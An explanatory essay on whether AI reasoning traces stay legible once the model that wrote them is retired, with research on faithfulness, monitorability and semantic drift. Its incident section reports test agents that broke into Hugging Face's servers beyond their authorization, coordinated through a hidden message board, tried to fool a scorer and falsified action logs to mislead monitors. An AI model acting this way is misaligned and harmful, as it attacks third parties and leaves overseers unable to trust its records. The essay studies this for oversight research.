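# Whether archived AI reasoning traces can still be read after the model that wrote them is retired

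## Reasoning traces and what is left of them when a model is retired

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes before it gives an answer or between actions. In it, the model may restate a problem, try an approach and drop it, check a sum, or consider whether its instructions allow a step. Because a trace is ordinary text, it can last far longer than the software that produced it. AI companies withdraw many of their models after a year or two, but a court, a hospital or a historian may want the record of what a model did for decades. Whether anyone could still understand that record depends on how much of its meaning is in the words themselves and how much a reader could recover only by running the model that wrote them.

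Most research on traces concerns models still in service. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that because some AI systems reason in human language, people can monitor that reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity may be fragile. The paper had about forty signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This kind of monitoring happens while the model works or soon after, when people can usually ask the same model further questions, but someone reading a retired model's trace may have only the text.

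### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that can issue commands to a computer, read the results and act on them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must use a particular flaw to extract a secret string from a target program. Some of the exercises have no solution, and agents assigned one of these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but these agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

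OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings appeared on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026).

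The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript logged one agent's commands, the computer's replies and the agent's raw reasoning trace. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only a few weeks after the event, most transcripts were already missing some small stretch of activity, partly because the agents' virtual machines had reset and wiped recent history. None gave the time of individual actions, so the investigators had to work out the timing themselves.

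Much of what the agents did is plain from their commands. They found login credentials exposed on the internet, uploaded a malicious dataset, and ended up running their own code on Hugging Face's machines. For some of the technical detail, METR relied on timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI had compiled. The investigators concluded from the traces that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed from reading the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would go through their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and passed. Someone who saw only the commands would have seen hundreds of agents go to enormous trouble, and might have guessed that they were after the answer keys.

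The figures behind this reading are less certain than its conclusion implies. The investigators used AI classifiers to review the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding task solutions or other agents' past runs, so most got both tags. They split the agents' primary motives about 60 to 30 between these two interests. METR says nobody had time to check the tags in detail.

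The traces also show that many of the agents did not mistake the attack for part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others asked whether the attack was ethical and went ahead anyway, and at least one decided not to take part. Someone reading only the commands could not have distinguished an agent that misunderstood its task from one that understood it and carried on.

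The traces also turned out to be useful for checking the action logs, which some agents had learned to falsify so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the log shows "SPOOFTEST", and in the next trace the agent remarks that the spoof has worked. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one wondered in its trace whether anybody logged its thoughts at all. For these entries, then, the reasoning was more trustworthy than the action log. However, all the falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice.

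Gizmodo quotes Greenblatt as writing that the absence of the traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation". The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told him that reading the traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and the outside evaluators could piece the incident together. These are informed judgements, but nobody has tested them by repeating the inquiry without the traces. Still, Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis himself, and the findings on motive and on what the agents knew rely heavily on the traces.

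The work was still difficult. Greenblatt wrote on X that there was so much text that the team had to rely on AI agents to read it, and that their output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The team did not learn parts of the story it now considers central until almost the end. He listed a few reasons the job was easier than it might be in future, including that the models reasoned in natural language.

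About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the report calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Encryption implies that a copy survived, but neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the agents and was still running. The investigators used it as their main reader model, which is a model that helps to interpret another model's trace. They therefore had to interpret the great majority of the traces without the model that wrote them, and they understood a fair amount of them.

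The investigators had advantages that a reader in 2050 would lack. They read the traces within weeks of their being written, and nine OpenAI researchers were available to answer questions. The model that read the traces came from the same company as the agents and, in Greenblatt's view, was about as capable. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries of this sort to establish, among other things, whether an agent would have behaved even worse under different circumstances. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave that question out of this inquiry. A trace may hint at the answer, but testing it properly requires running the model in those circumstances.

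### How a model comes to write a trace

A little of the machinery is necessary here, because it determines what a trace leaves out.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed, numbered list called its vocabulary. The list often has 100,000 entries or more. The model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Two versions with the same brand name but different weights are, strictly speaking, different models.

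To produce one token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. The temporary numbers computed along the way are called activations. The stack finally produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

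The system records only the chosen token and discards the activations once they are no longer needed. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it consist of many thousands of numbers. Anyone with the same weights and the exact same tokens can recompute the activations, but the text alone is not enough.

This also explains why writing things down helps a model. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. A longer calculation has to continue in the text. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but only from a lower layer to a higher one, so in a standard model a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Kahn describes the trace as a scratch pad whose contents pass through all the layers again to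 produce the next step.

A reasoning trace never records all of a model's computation. Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that ordinary layers also compute in hidden states before each token appears, and that a larger model may do more of its work there and need fewer written steps. A model may solve an easy sum without writing any steps at all. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, which is a separate question from whether a reader can understand the trace.

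Early language models wrote out their steps mainly when a user asked them to. Reasoning models are trained to do it, usually through reinforcement learning on final answers. For example, a model receives a mathematics problem with a known solution and writes many attempts, each with a trace and an answer. A grader then scores every attempt. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with the known solution, or another language model that reads the transcript and produces a score, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains for recent OpenAI models. Training then shifts the weights slightly, making the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The cycle repeats many times.

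Let *x* be the problem, *z* the trace and *y* the answer. The model draws *z* given *x*, and then *y* given *x* and *z*. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average of a reward *R*(*x*, *y*), which does not take *z* as an input. Training still changes the trace, because the shift in the weights applies to every token of a successful attempt, including those in *z*. The model comes to write whatever text tends to precede a good answer. The trace will be clear if a clear explanation does that, but the reward does not favor a clear explanation over a private abbreviation that works equally well.

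Traces mostly start out readable because the model was first trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Reinforcement learning starts from the writing patterns the model learned then, but its objective has no term that preserves them.

Developers could add such a term by grading the traces too. They generally try not to, because a model might then learn to write traces that score well regardless of what it goes on to do. But according to Redwood Research, graders in some of OpenAI's training runs had access to the traces, and Anthropic has accidentally graded traces as well. A later reader would therefore want to know how the developer trained the model, as well as what the model wrote.

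### What retirement changes

A model is retired when its developer stops making it available, whether or not the developer keeps the weights. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of models and dates, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, after which requests for it return an error. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

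A model may be in service for only a short time. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 3 in early 2024, and the model's full technical name includes the date 29 February 2024. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 June 2025 and retired it on 5 January 2026, a little over 22 months after the date in the name. Opus 3 was in service longer than most of its successors.

| Model | Date in its technical name | Retirement date | Months between |
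|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

The dates come from Anthropic and apply to platforms it runs itself. Some cloud providers, such as Amazon Bedrock, keep their own schedules. Models that a developer never releases have no public schedule. HPIM was attacking Hugging Face in the second week of July, and nobody could query it when the investigators began working on it that summer.

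These periods are short compared with the time a record may be needed. A patient treated in 2025 on the advice of an AI system may have reason to ask about that treatment in 2045. By then, the model will have been out of service for nearly as long as the file has existed.

Retiring a model does not change its stored reasoning traces, but customers can no longer use the model to investigate them. For example, they can't ask it what an abbreviation stood for, have it continue from a chosen line, or run the old text through its weights and examine the activations. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement. It has promised to preserve the weights of past models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. Until it does, the company decides who can use them.

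The replacement that a developer recommends does not make up for the loss of the retired model. Anthropic now points former users of Claude Opus 3 to Claude Opus 4.8, which has different weights. Opus 4.8 may well read an Opus 3 transcript intelligently, but it has no more direct access to the original computation than a person has, so its explanation of an odd phrase is an interpretation.

Even while a model is still in service, a customer may be unable to repeat an old run with its recorded settings because the programming interface no longer accepts them. Starting with the interface version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects three settings, including temperature, that control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

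Much of this does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run the model after its developer retires it, as long as they keep a copy and have suitable hardware.

### Raw, summarised and encrypted records

So far "the trace" has meant the raw text the model wrote. For most commercial models, customers have only a summary of that text, an encrypted copy of it, or both.

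Developers hold the raw traces and have commercial reasons not to release them. A rival can train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, and written-out reasoning is especially useful for this. Kahn notes that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying reasoning steps in this way. The investigators invited to examine the Hugging Face attack included more than 100 raw excerpts from traces in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the published version, and METR paraphrased others.

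Outsiders' access to raw traces thus depends on the developer's cooperation, and the terms of that cooperation can cause conflict inside the company. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper, wrote that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three had mishandled sensitive information.

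A summary is a shorter text in ordinary prose that describes roughly what the trace contained. An encrypted reasoning block contains the reasoning itself, in a form the customer cannot read. The developer's server encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer, who stores it and returns it with the next request. The server then decrypts it and gives the text back to the model. This is useful when a task runs over several requests, because the model does better if it can see its earlier reasoning, but the developer does not want to show that reasoning to the customer, and the customer may not want the developer to store it.

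By late 2025, the three large American developers handled reasoning traces in similar ways. OpenAI withheld the raw trace, supplied a summary on request, and could include an encrypted copy of the reasoning for reuse. Google's interface for its Gemini models offered "thought summaries" and "thought signatures", encrypted data for the customer to pass back. Anthropic returned the full trace for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but for the Claude 4 models it returned a summary written by a separate model and put the encrypted full reasoning in a signature field. These arrangements change with new versions, so what an archive contains depends on the date of the request as well as the model.

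Suppose a law firm used Claude Opus 4.1 in the autumn of 2025 and saved everything it received. Its archive today would hold the firm's questions, the model's answers, any commands the model issued and their results, the summaries, and the encrypted blocks. The firm could use the blocks only by sending them back to the model, which has been out of service since August 2026. It could read one only if Anthropic had kept the right key and was willing to use it. Developers commonly delete business customers' data after a set period, so an encrypted block in the customer's archive might be the only complete copy of a trace.

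A person with the key could read the full text of the encrypted block without the weights of Claude Opus 4.1, but the weights alone would not let them decrypt it. Anyone who holds only encrypted records therefore needs the key before questions about the model become relevant.

A firm that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 a few months earlier is better placed, because it has the raw traces in its own files even though the model has been retired. Claude Opus 3 had no separate reasoning mode, so any steps it wrote out at a user's request are in the body of its replies.

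The summaries remain legible whatever happens to the model or the key, but they cannot replace the raw trace as the archival copy because a summary is already somebody's interpretation. Where the raw trace is ambiguous, the person or model summarizing it has to choose a reading or leave the passage out, and the wording that would have let another reader disagree is lost. METR was unusually careful about this. Its report puts paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets and marks where the investigators were unsure what the original meant. In one paraphrase, an agent notes that nobody has vetoed its plan and then resolves to "proceed with unknown task". In several others, the word "Excitement" replaces whatever the agent actually wrote. A reader of the published report can see that something was unclear but cannot return to the original wording to interpret it again. Summaries made for ordinary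 users do not normally carry such marks.

Summaries written by AI models have their own biases. One agent in the attack submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The reader model's write-up did not explicitly say that this was deceptive, and METR judged the write-up substantially misleading. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. These write-ups were working notes for an inquiry, longer and more probing than the summary a customer sees, and the people using them could check the transcript.

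The investigators could read the reasoning traces only while they were at OpenAI. They had already left when they wrote up an episode in which an agent seemed ready to sacrifice its own task for the group, so they had only an analysis agent's notes to work from. The notes did not make clear whether anyone had confirmed that the agent went through with it, and the report has to leave that question open.

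The team did correct a misreading of the word "PHASEONE", which appears throughout the message board and the traces. The investigators first took it for a stage in one of the agents' large joint projects, as most English speakers would. On their third visit, with a much fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was a name. An agent had named itself after its exercise, in which the target program was PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, and a successor with the same exercise took over the name and went on to direct much of the cheating research. The team corrected the mistake without being able to query HPIM, but it needed the raw text to do so. If the investigators had kept only a summary written after the second visit, it would have described the first phase of a project in clear English, and later readers would have had no grounds to doubt it.

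## What legibility means: readable by whom, and for which question

A text can be legible to the same reader for one question but not for another. The investigators who misread the name PHASEONE could still tell from the same text which commands the agents had run.

Legibility depends on the reader and the question as well as the text. A trace is legible to a reader for a given question to the extent that the reader can answer the question correctly with the trace but not without it. The second condition is needed because a reader who already knows the answer will get it right whatever the trace contains.

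Researchers who measure legibility usually decide in advance who the reader is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) assumes a reader with the same language abilities as the user who prompted the model. On its scale of 0 to 4, flawless reasoning in Chinese scores 0 if the user wrote in English. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, defines comprehensibility by a human reader who has no outside context, although a language model does the judging. People who archive a trace today cannot specify its reader this way, because they don't know who will open it in 2050 or what that person will know.

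### Faithfulness, completeness and monitorability

A trace can read well and still be unfaithful to the computation that produced the answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives an example from a small Llama model that was deliberately trained on wrong traces with right answers. Asked where Morus Hasratyan also worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966, the model wrote that it needed the fact that he worked for the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959. It then answered, correctly, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia. Anyone who knows English can follow that trace, but a job at Cranwell in 1959 doesn't support the answer, so the model must have reached it some other way. The example proves that such a mismatch is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

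A trace can also be faithful but unreadable. Suppose a model adds a long column of figures, recording each running total as an invented symbol and using that symbol in the next step. The trace reflects the calculation exactly, since changing one symbol would change the final sum, but nobody could read it without a key to the symbols. Real traces may come close to this. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably harmed the models' performance. The models evidently used those passages somehow, though a passage can be useful to a model without faithfully recording its reasoning.

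A trace is complete if it contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Emmons and colleagues call this coverage. A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" is legible but almost entirely incomplete. A full proof is complete even if the user cannot read the language it is written in, though it is illegible to that user. When the researchers deleted an important step from good traces, the coverage score dropped, but the legibility score often stayed high. A reader of an archived trace may therefore not notice a missing step if the prose is fluent.

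Monitorability is how well someone who sees a model's output can predict particular facts about its behaviour. Suppose a trace is mostly garbled but contains the phrase "edit the test so that it passes". That phrase is enough for a monitor looking for cheating but of little use to a programmer trying to understand the code. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures monitorability with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one kind of test, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and see whether its behaviour changes. They then check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the hint made a difference. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cautions that a model giving the hinted answer might have given it anyway. To find out, someone has to run the model without the hint.

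These properties often go together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training models to be more faithful also tended to raise the legibility scores that a model grader gave their traces. But a high score on one property does not guarantee the others, as the Hasratyan example shows.

### Five questions a reviewer may ask

Suppose that in 2025 an AI system advised a hospital not to scan a patient, and that in 2045 a reviewer opens the file and finds the trace. The reviewer might ask:

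1. What did the model decide? Here, it advised against a scan and suggested another appointment in six weeks.
2. What reasons did it state? The trace mentions the patient's age and a normal blood test.
3. Which reasons were operative, meaning that they actually made the difference? The model may have relied on a remark in the referral letter that its trace never mentions.
4. What would have happened otherwise? If the blood test had been abnormal, the model might have recommended the scan, or it might not.
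5. Is the record genuine? The reviewer needs to know that this model wrote this text at the stated time and that nobody has altered it since.

A clear trace may be enough to answer questions 1 and 2. It can suggest answers to questions 3 and 4, but the model's statement that a blood test mattered is only evidence that it did. Clarity doesn't help with question 5, because a forged trace can also be clear.

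People seem to be much better at question 2 than at question 3. In a human study in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), participants read reasoning from several AI models and answered multiple-choice questions about it, such as which main point most of the attempts relied on. The answer key came from raters who had read the attempts. Participants chose correctly 79% to 82% of the time, depending on how the reasoning was laid out.

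Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested something close to question 3. They gave 80 university graduates traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved school mathematics problems. To create the answer key, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the same model regenerate a later sentence, and noted whether its meaning changed. Participants then saw four earlier sentences and tried to pick the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular choice on each question was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

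One of their examples explains much of this. A model is working out how far James runs in a week, and the sentence in question is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that gives the same distance looks like the obvious one. The original problem also gave the distance, so the model could continue without that earlier sentence. When the filler sentence was removed, the model started the calculation in a different place.

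The result is less damaging than it first appears, because Levy and colleagues measured what influenced the next sentence, while a reviewer usually wants to know what determined the final answer. Participants might have been better at identifying that. Still, the traces were about as easy to read as traces get, and participants had almost no idea which parts were affecting the model. The researchers could establish this only by running the model again.

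### Asking readers for a rating

The simplest way to measure legibility is to ask someone to rate it. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces from five models on difficult problems that the models had solved correctly. Average legibility scores ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader gave lower scores to traces that the researchers had deliberately scrambled. But they acknowledge that they do not know all the ways traces might become unreadable outside benchmarks, so the scores could be too high.

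Human raters have been harsher. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. (One passage says 125, but the abstract and method description both say 100.) Each person saw five questions about overlapping events in people's lives, with an answer and a trace for each. Each of four groups of 25 saw a different kind of trace: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or short traces a program assembled from the relevant facts.

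Participants rated the traces from 1 to 5 on several statements, including whether they could follow each step without confusion. On this statement, the raw R1 traces scored 3.46, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. For mental demand, the raw traces scored 4.65 out of 5 and the program's traces 2.31. These figures are reported in the paper as medians, although numbers like 3.46 look more like averages.

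Traces that are tiresome for a person to read can evidently still help a model learn a task. When the researchers fine-tuned four small models on each kind of trace, the raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four.

However, a trace can be tiresome to read and still be comprehensible. The program's traces were a couple of sentences long, while R1's tend to be long and rambling, so the ratings partly reflect length. Participants also never had to use the traces. They could have misunderstood a trace, as the investigators did with PHASEONE, and still given it 5 for clarity, or given it 3 after working out exactly what it meant. A historian would normally prefer the original to a summary, even if the summary is more pleasant to read.

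### Testing whether a reader can use the trace

A stricter approach is to give the reader a task and see whether the trace helps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, with small language models as the readers. They collected traces from twelve reasoning models with published weights, using 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

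The full text of *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gives a total of 84,396 traces, one per model for each problem. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 85,000. The test with small readers used fewer traces because it covered only problems that all twelve models had solved. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of such problems as 1,761, which would mean about 21,000 traces.

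The readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). Each reader received a problem and the beginning of a trace, continued the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens, and answered. The researchers repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace. Let μ(*x*) be the proportion of correct answers when readers have seen the first *x* percent. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the average of μ(*x*) for *x* = 2, 4, 6, …, 100. A model scores well if its traces help readers early on as well as at the end.

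| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer (1 = most useful to weak readers) | Rank for length (1 = shortest traces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
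| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

In Roytburg and colleagues' results, transfer was more strongly correlated with trace length (+0.68) than with accuracy (−0.39, which is fairly weak). The four models with the longest traces took the top four places for transfer. Shorter traces leave more for the reader to fill in, which a small reader model often can't do. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer. This is true of the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were third and fourth for accuracy, and their traces were among the most useful.

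Length does not fully explain the ranking. The ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers adjusted for length, when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and when they used other reader models.

In a test closer to a reviewer's work, the researchers also had a larger model insert errors into some of the traces and asked small models to judge which traces were wrong. For mathematics, the judges raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with high transfer scores. For the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. They think the small models didn't know enough science to check the claims, in which case the traces themselves may have been legible.

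### Right answers without understanding

A reader can reach the right answer without understanding why the writer reached it. The reader may have solved the problem independently or copied the answer from the trace.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate these possibilities. They gave traces from three models ("providers") to four weaker models ("receivers"). They cut each trace into ten segments and showed the receivers the first segment, then the first two, and so on. The receiver either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers; MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles solved by filling in a grid from clues.

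With the complete trace, the receivers fell short of the providers by an average of only 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. One receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only about 16% of the AIME problems without help. Judged by final accuracy alone, these traces look very legible.

The partial traces gave different results. When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the trace gave the answer, so they were mostly copying. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before that point, so they must have got something useful from the unfinished work. This was often a good way to set up the problem, and about as often a partial calculation.

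On MMLU-Pro, the receivers' own knowledge played a larger part. Some did noticeably better than others before seeing any of the trace, and even when they had to answer immediately, 64.4% of first successes came before the trace gave the answer. On ZebraLogic, receivers that had to answer immediately first succeeded after an average of 82.8% of the grid's entries had appeared. When they could continue reasoning, the average was 37.7%.

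So the receiver may reach a correct answer by copying it, by building on the trace, or by already knowing the subject. Only building on the trace requires much understanding of it, and even then the receiver may continue in a way the provider never did. Cheng and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the traces faithfully explain the models' behaviour.

One remedy is to hide the question, as Sullivan and Koller did. They showed small models part of a trace and asked them to guess the writer's answer, whether or not it was correct. A reader can't solve a problem it hasn't seen, so it has to rely on the trace. This better tests whether the reader is following the writer, but the reader can still copy an answer from the text, and a correct guess doesn't show which reasons led to the answer.

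Another approach is to check whether a trace leads different readers to the same wrong answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same traces, after using another model to remove any stated answers. On a set of medical calculations, the models agreed with one another 66% of the time, up from 25% without a trace, but some of that agreement was on wrong answers. A shared mistake is good evidence that the readers were using the trace, because they would have been unlikely to make the same mistake separately. It also shows that agreement among several models reading an old record would not guarantee that their answer is correct.

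Different measures of legibility can give very different results for the same model. A Gemini grader gave DeepSeek-R1's traces 99.2% for legibility, but human raters placed them last of four kinds of trace, and they ranked third of twelve for usefulness to weak models. The grader gave GPT-OSS-120B's traces 99.7%, but they ranked eleventh for usefulness. These results are compatible because the readers and tasks were different, but a legibility score attached to an archived trace would mean very little without a note of who read the trace and for what purpose.

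### From today's readers to a reader in 2050

All the readers in these studies come from the same period as the writers. The models were trained on overlapping text, and some belong to the same family. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, two of the three providers and two of the four receivers were Qwen3 models. The human participants also live in the world that produced the training text. When a trace leaves something out, such readers can often fill it in from shared habits and knowledge, and a test score will not show that they did.

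Even closely related models may not be able to read one another's traces. Sullivan and Koller trained several copies of the same small model on the same school mathematics problems, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of the training. For the Llama and Gemma models, copies trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's traces than copies that had learned from worked examples. The opposite was true for Qwen. Pal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased agreement among readers of two models' traces, but those readers could also see the problem being solved. These small experiments do not show how well a company's later models will read the traces of its earlier ones.

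If a weak model can use a trace today without access to the generating model, most of what it needs is in the trace's words and the general knowledge of the period. A reader in 2050 who still has that knowledge, perhaps from old textbooks or from an old reader model with published weights, should do about as well. Mathematics is the most favourable case because a reader can check each line against the one before. If a small model fails to use a trace today, that is weak evidence that readers in 2050 will fail, because they may know far more.

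This can't be assumed to hold for every kind of trace, because the benchmarks consist of self-contained problems with known answers. An agent's working trace may refer to file names, colleagues, software and earlier messages that a later reader can't look up unless someone kept a record of them. There may also be no answer key for the question that matters, such as why the agent ignored an instruction, and without one the reader can't tell a confident misreading from a correct reading.

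Agreement among several readers is only a partial safeguard. Cheng and colleagues tried accepting an answer as soon as all four receivers agreed on it. On AIME, when receivers had to answer immediately, the accepted answers were 11.9 percentage points less accurate than the provider's. Waiting until the agreement had lasted for two consecutive portions of the trace removed the loss, but by then the trace had usually given the answer. A reviewer asking about an agent's motives may be reading a trace that never states them.

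Researchers could partly simulate the gap in time now by giving a 2026 trace, without its surrounding files, to a reader model whose training text stops years earlier. They could then ask the model about both the trace's stated reasons and its final answer. The gap would run in the wrong direction, since the reader would be older than the trace, but the experiment would at least show how much today's readers rely on being from the same period as the trace.

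## Ordinary words that take on private meanings

When a model uses an everyday word such as "watchers" in a private sense, a reader may never suspect a problem, because the sentence stays grammatical and the usual meaning often partly fits. With PHASEONE, a reader could at least see that the term might need explaining.

Researchers use the term "semantic drift" for the gradual change of a word's meaning in a model's traces. Drift happens during training and stops when training stops, so all the traces from one released version share the same verbal habits. This makes them considerably easier to decode later.

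### Why training on outcomes lets meanings move

Suppose a model in outcome-based training, which rewards only the final answer, sometimes calls the program that marks its work "the scorer" and sometimes "the watchers". If "watchers" happens to appear in more of the successful attempts, training makes the word more likely, even if it had nothing to do with the success. Because the reward doesn't penalise departures from a word's dictionary meaning, after enough rounds the model may write "watchers" routinely, and its later steps may come to depend on the new meaning.

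Sullivan and Koller gave this idea a mathematical form. Let *P* be the probability that human writers would produce each possible trace and answer, and let π be the probability that the model would. They define language drift as

LD(π) = the average, over problems *x*, of *D*(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It becomes large when the model gives almost no probability to text that people might well write.

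They first prove that outcome training sets no upper limit on this number. Their example uses a model π\* that always writes the trace a human would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Blending it with the starting model π₀ gives πₙ = π₀/(*n* + 1) + *n*π\*/(*n* + 1). As *n* grows, the average reward never falls below its starting value, but the drift increases without limit. Training on worked examples does limit drift, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts. Sullivan and Koller also prove that whatever limit a developer sets on drift, some looser limit would allow a higher reward.

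These proofs establish less than they seem to. A model that always wrote the same plain English sentence would also have drifted infinitely far by this definition, because it would give no probability to anything else a person might write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence in their last theorem can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the traces. They also say that outcome training makes drift possible but does not itself cause it.

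Experiments with small models suggest that drift appears when a model has to learn something new. Before training, Llama solved about 8% of the school mathematics problems, Gemma about 3% and Qwen about 61%. Outcome training raised these figures to 23%, 12% and 79%. The outcome-trained Llama and Gemma traces were harder for other models to follow than traces from copies trained on worked solutions. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. This fits the hypothesis, but the experiments compare only one model with two others on a single set of problems, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting score.

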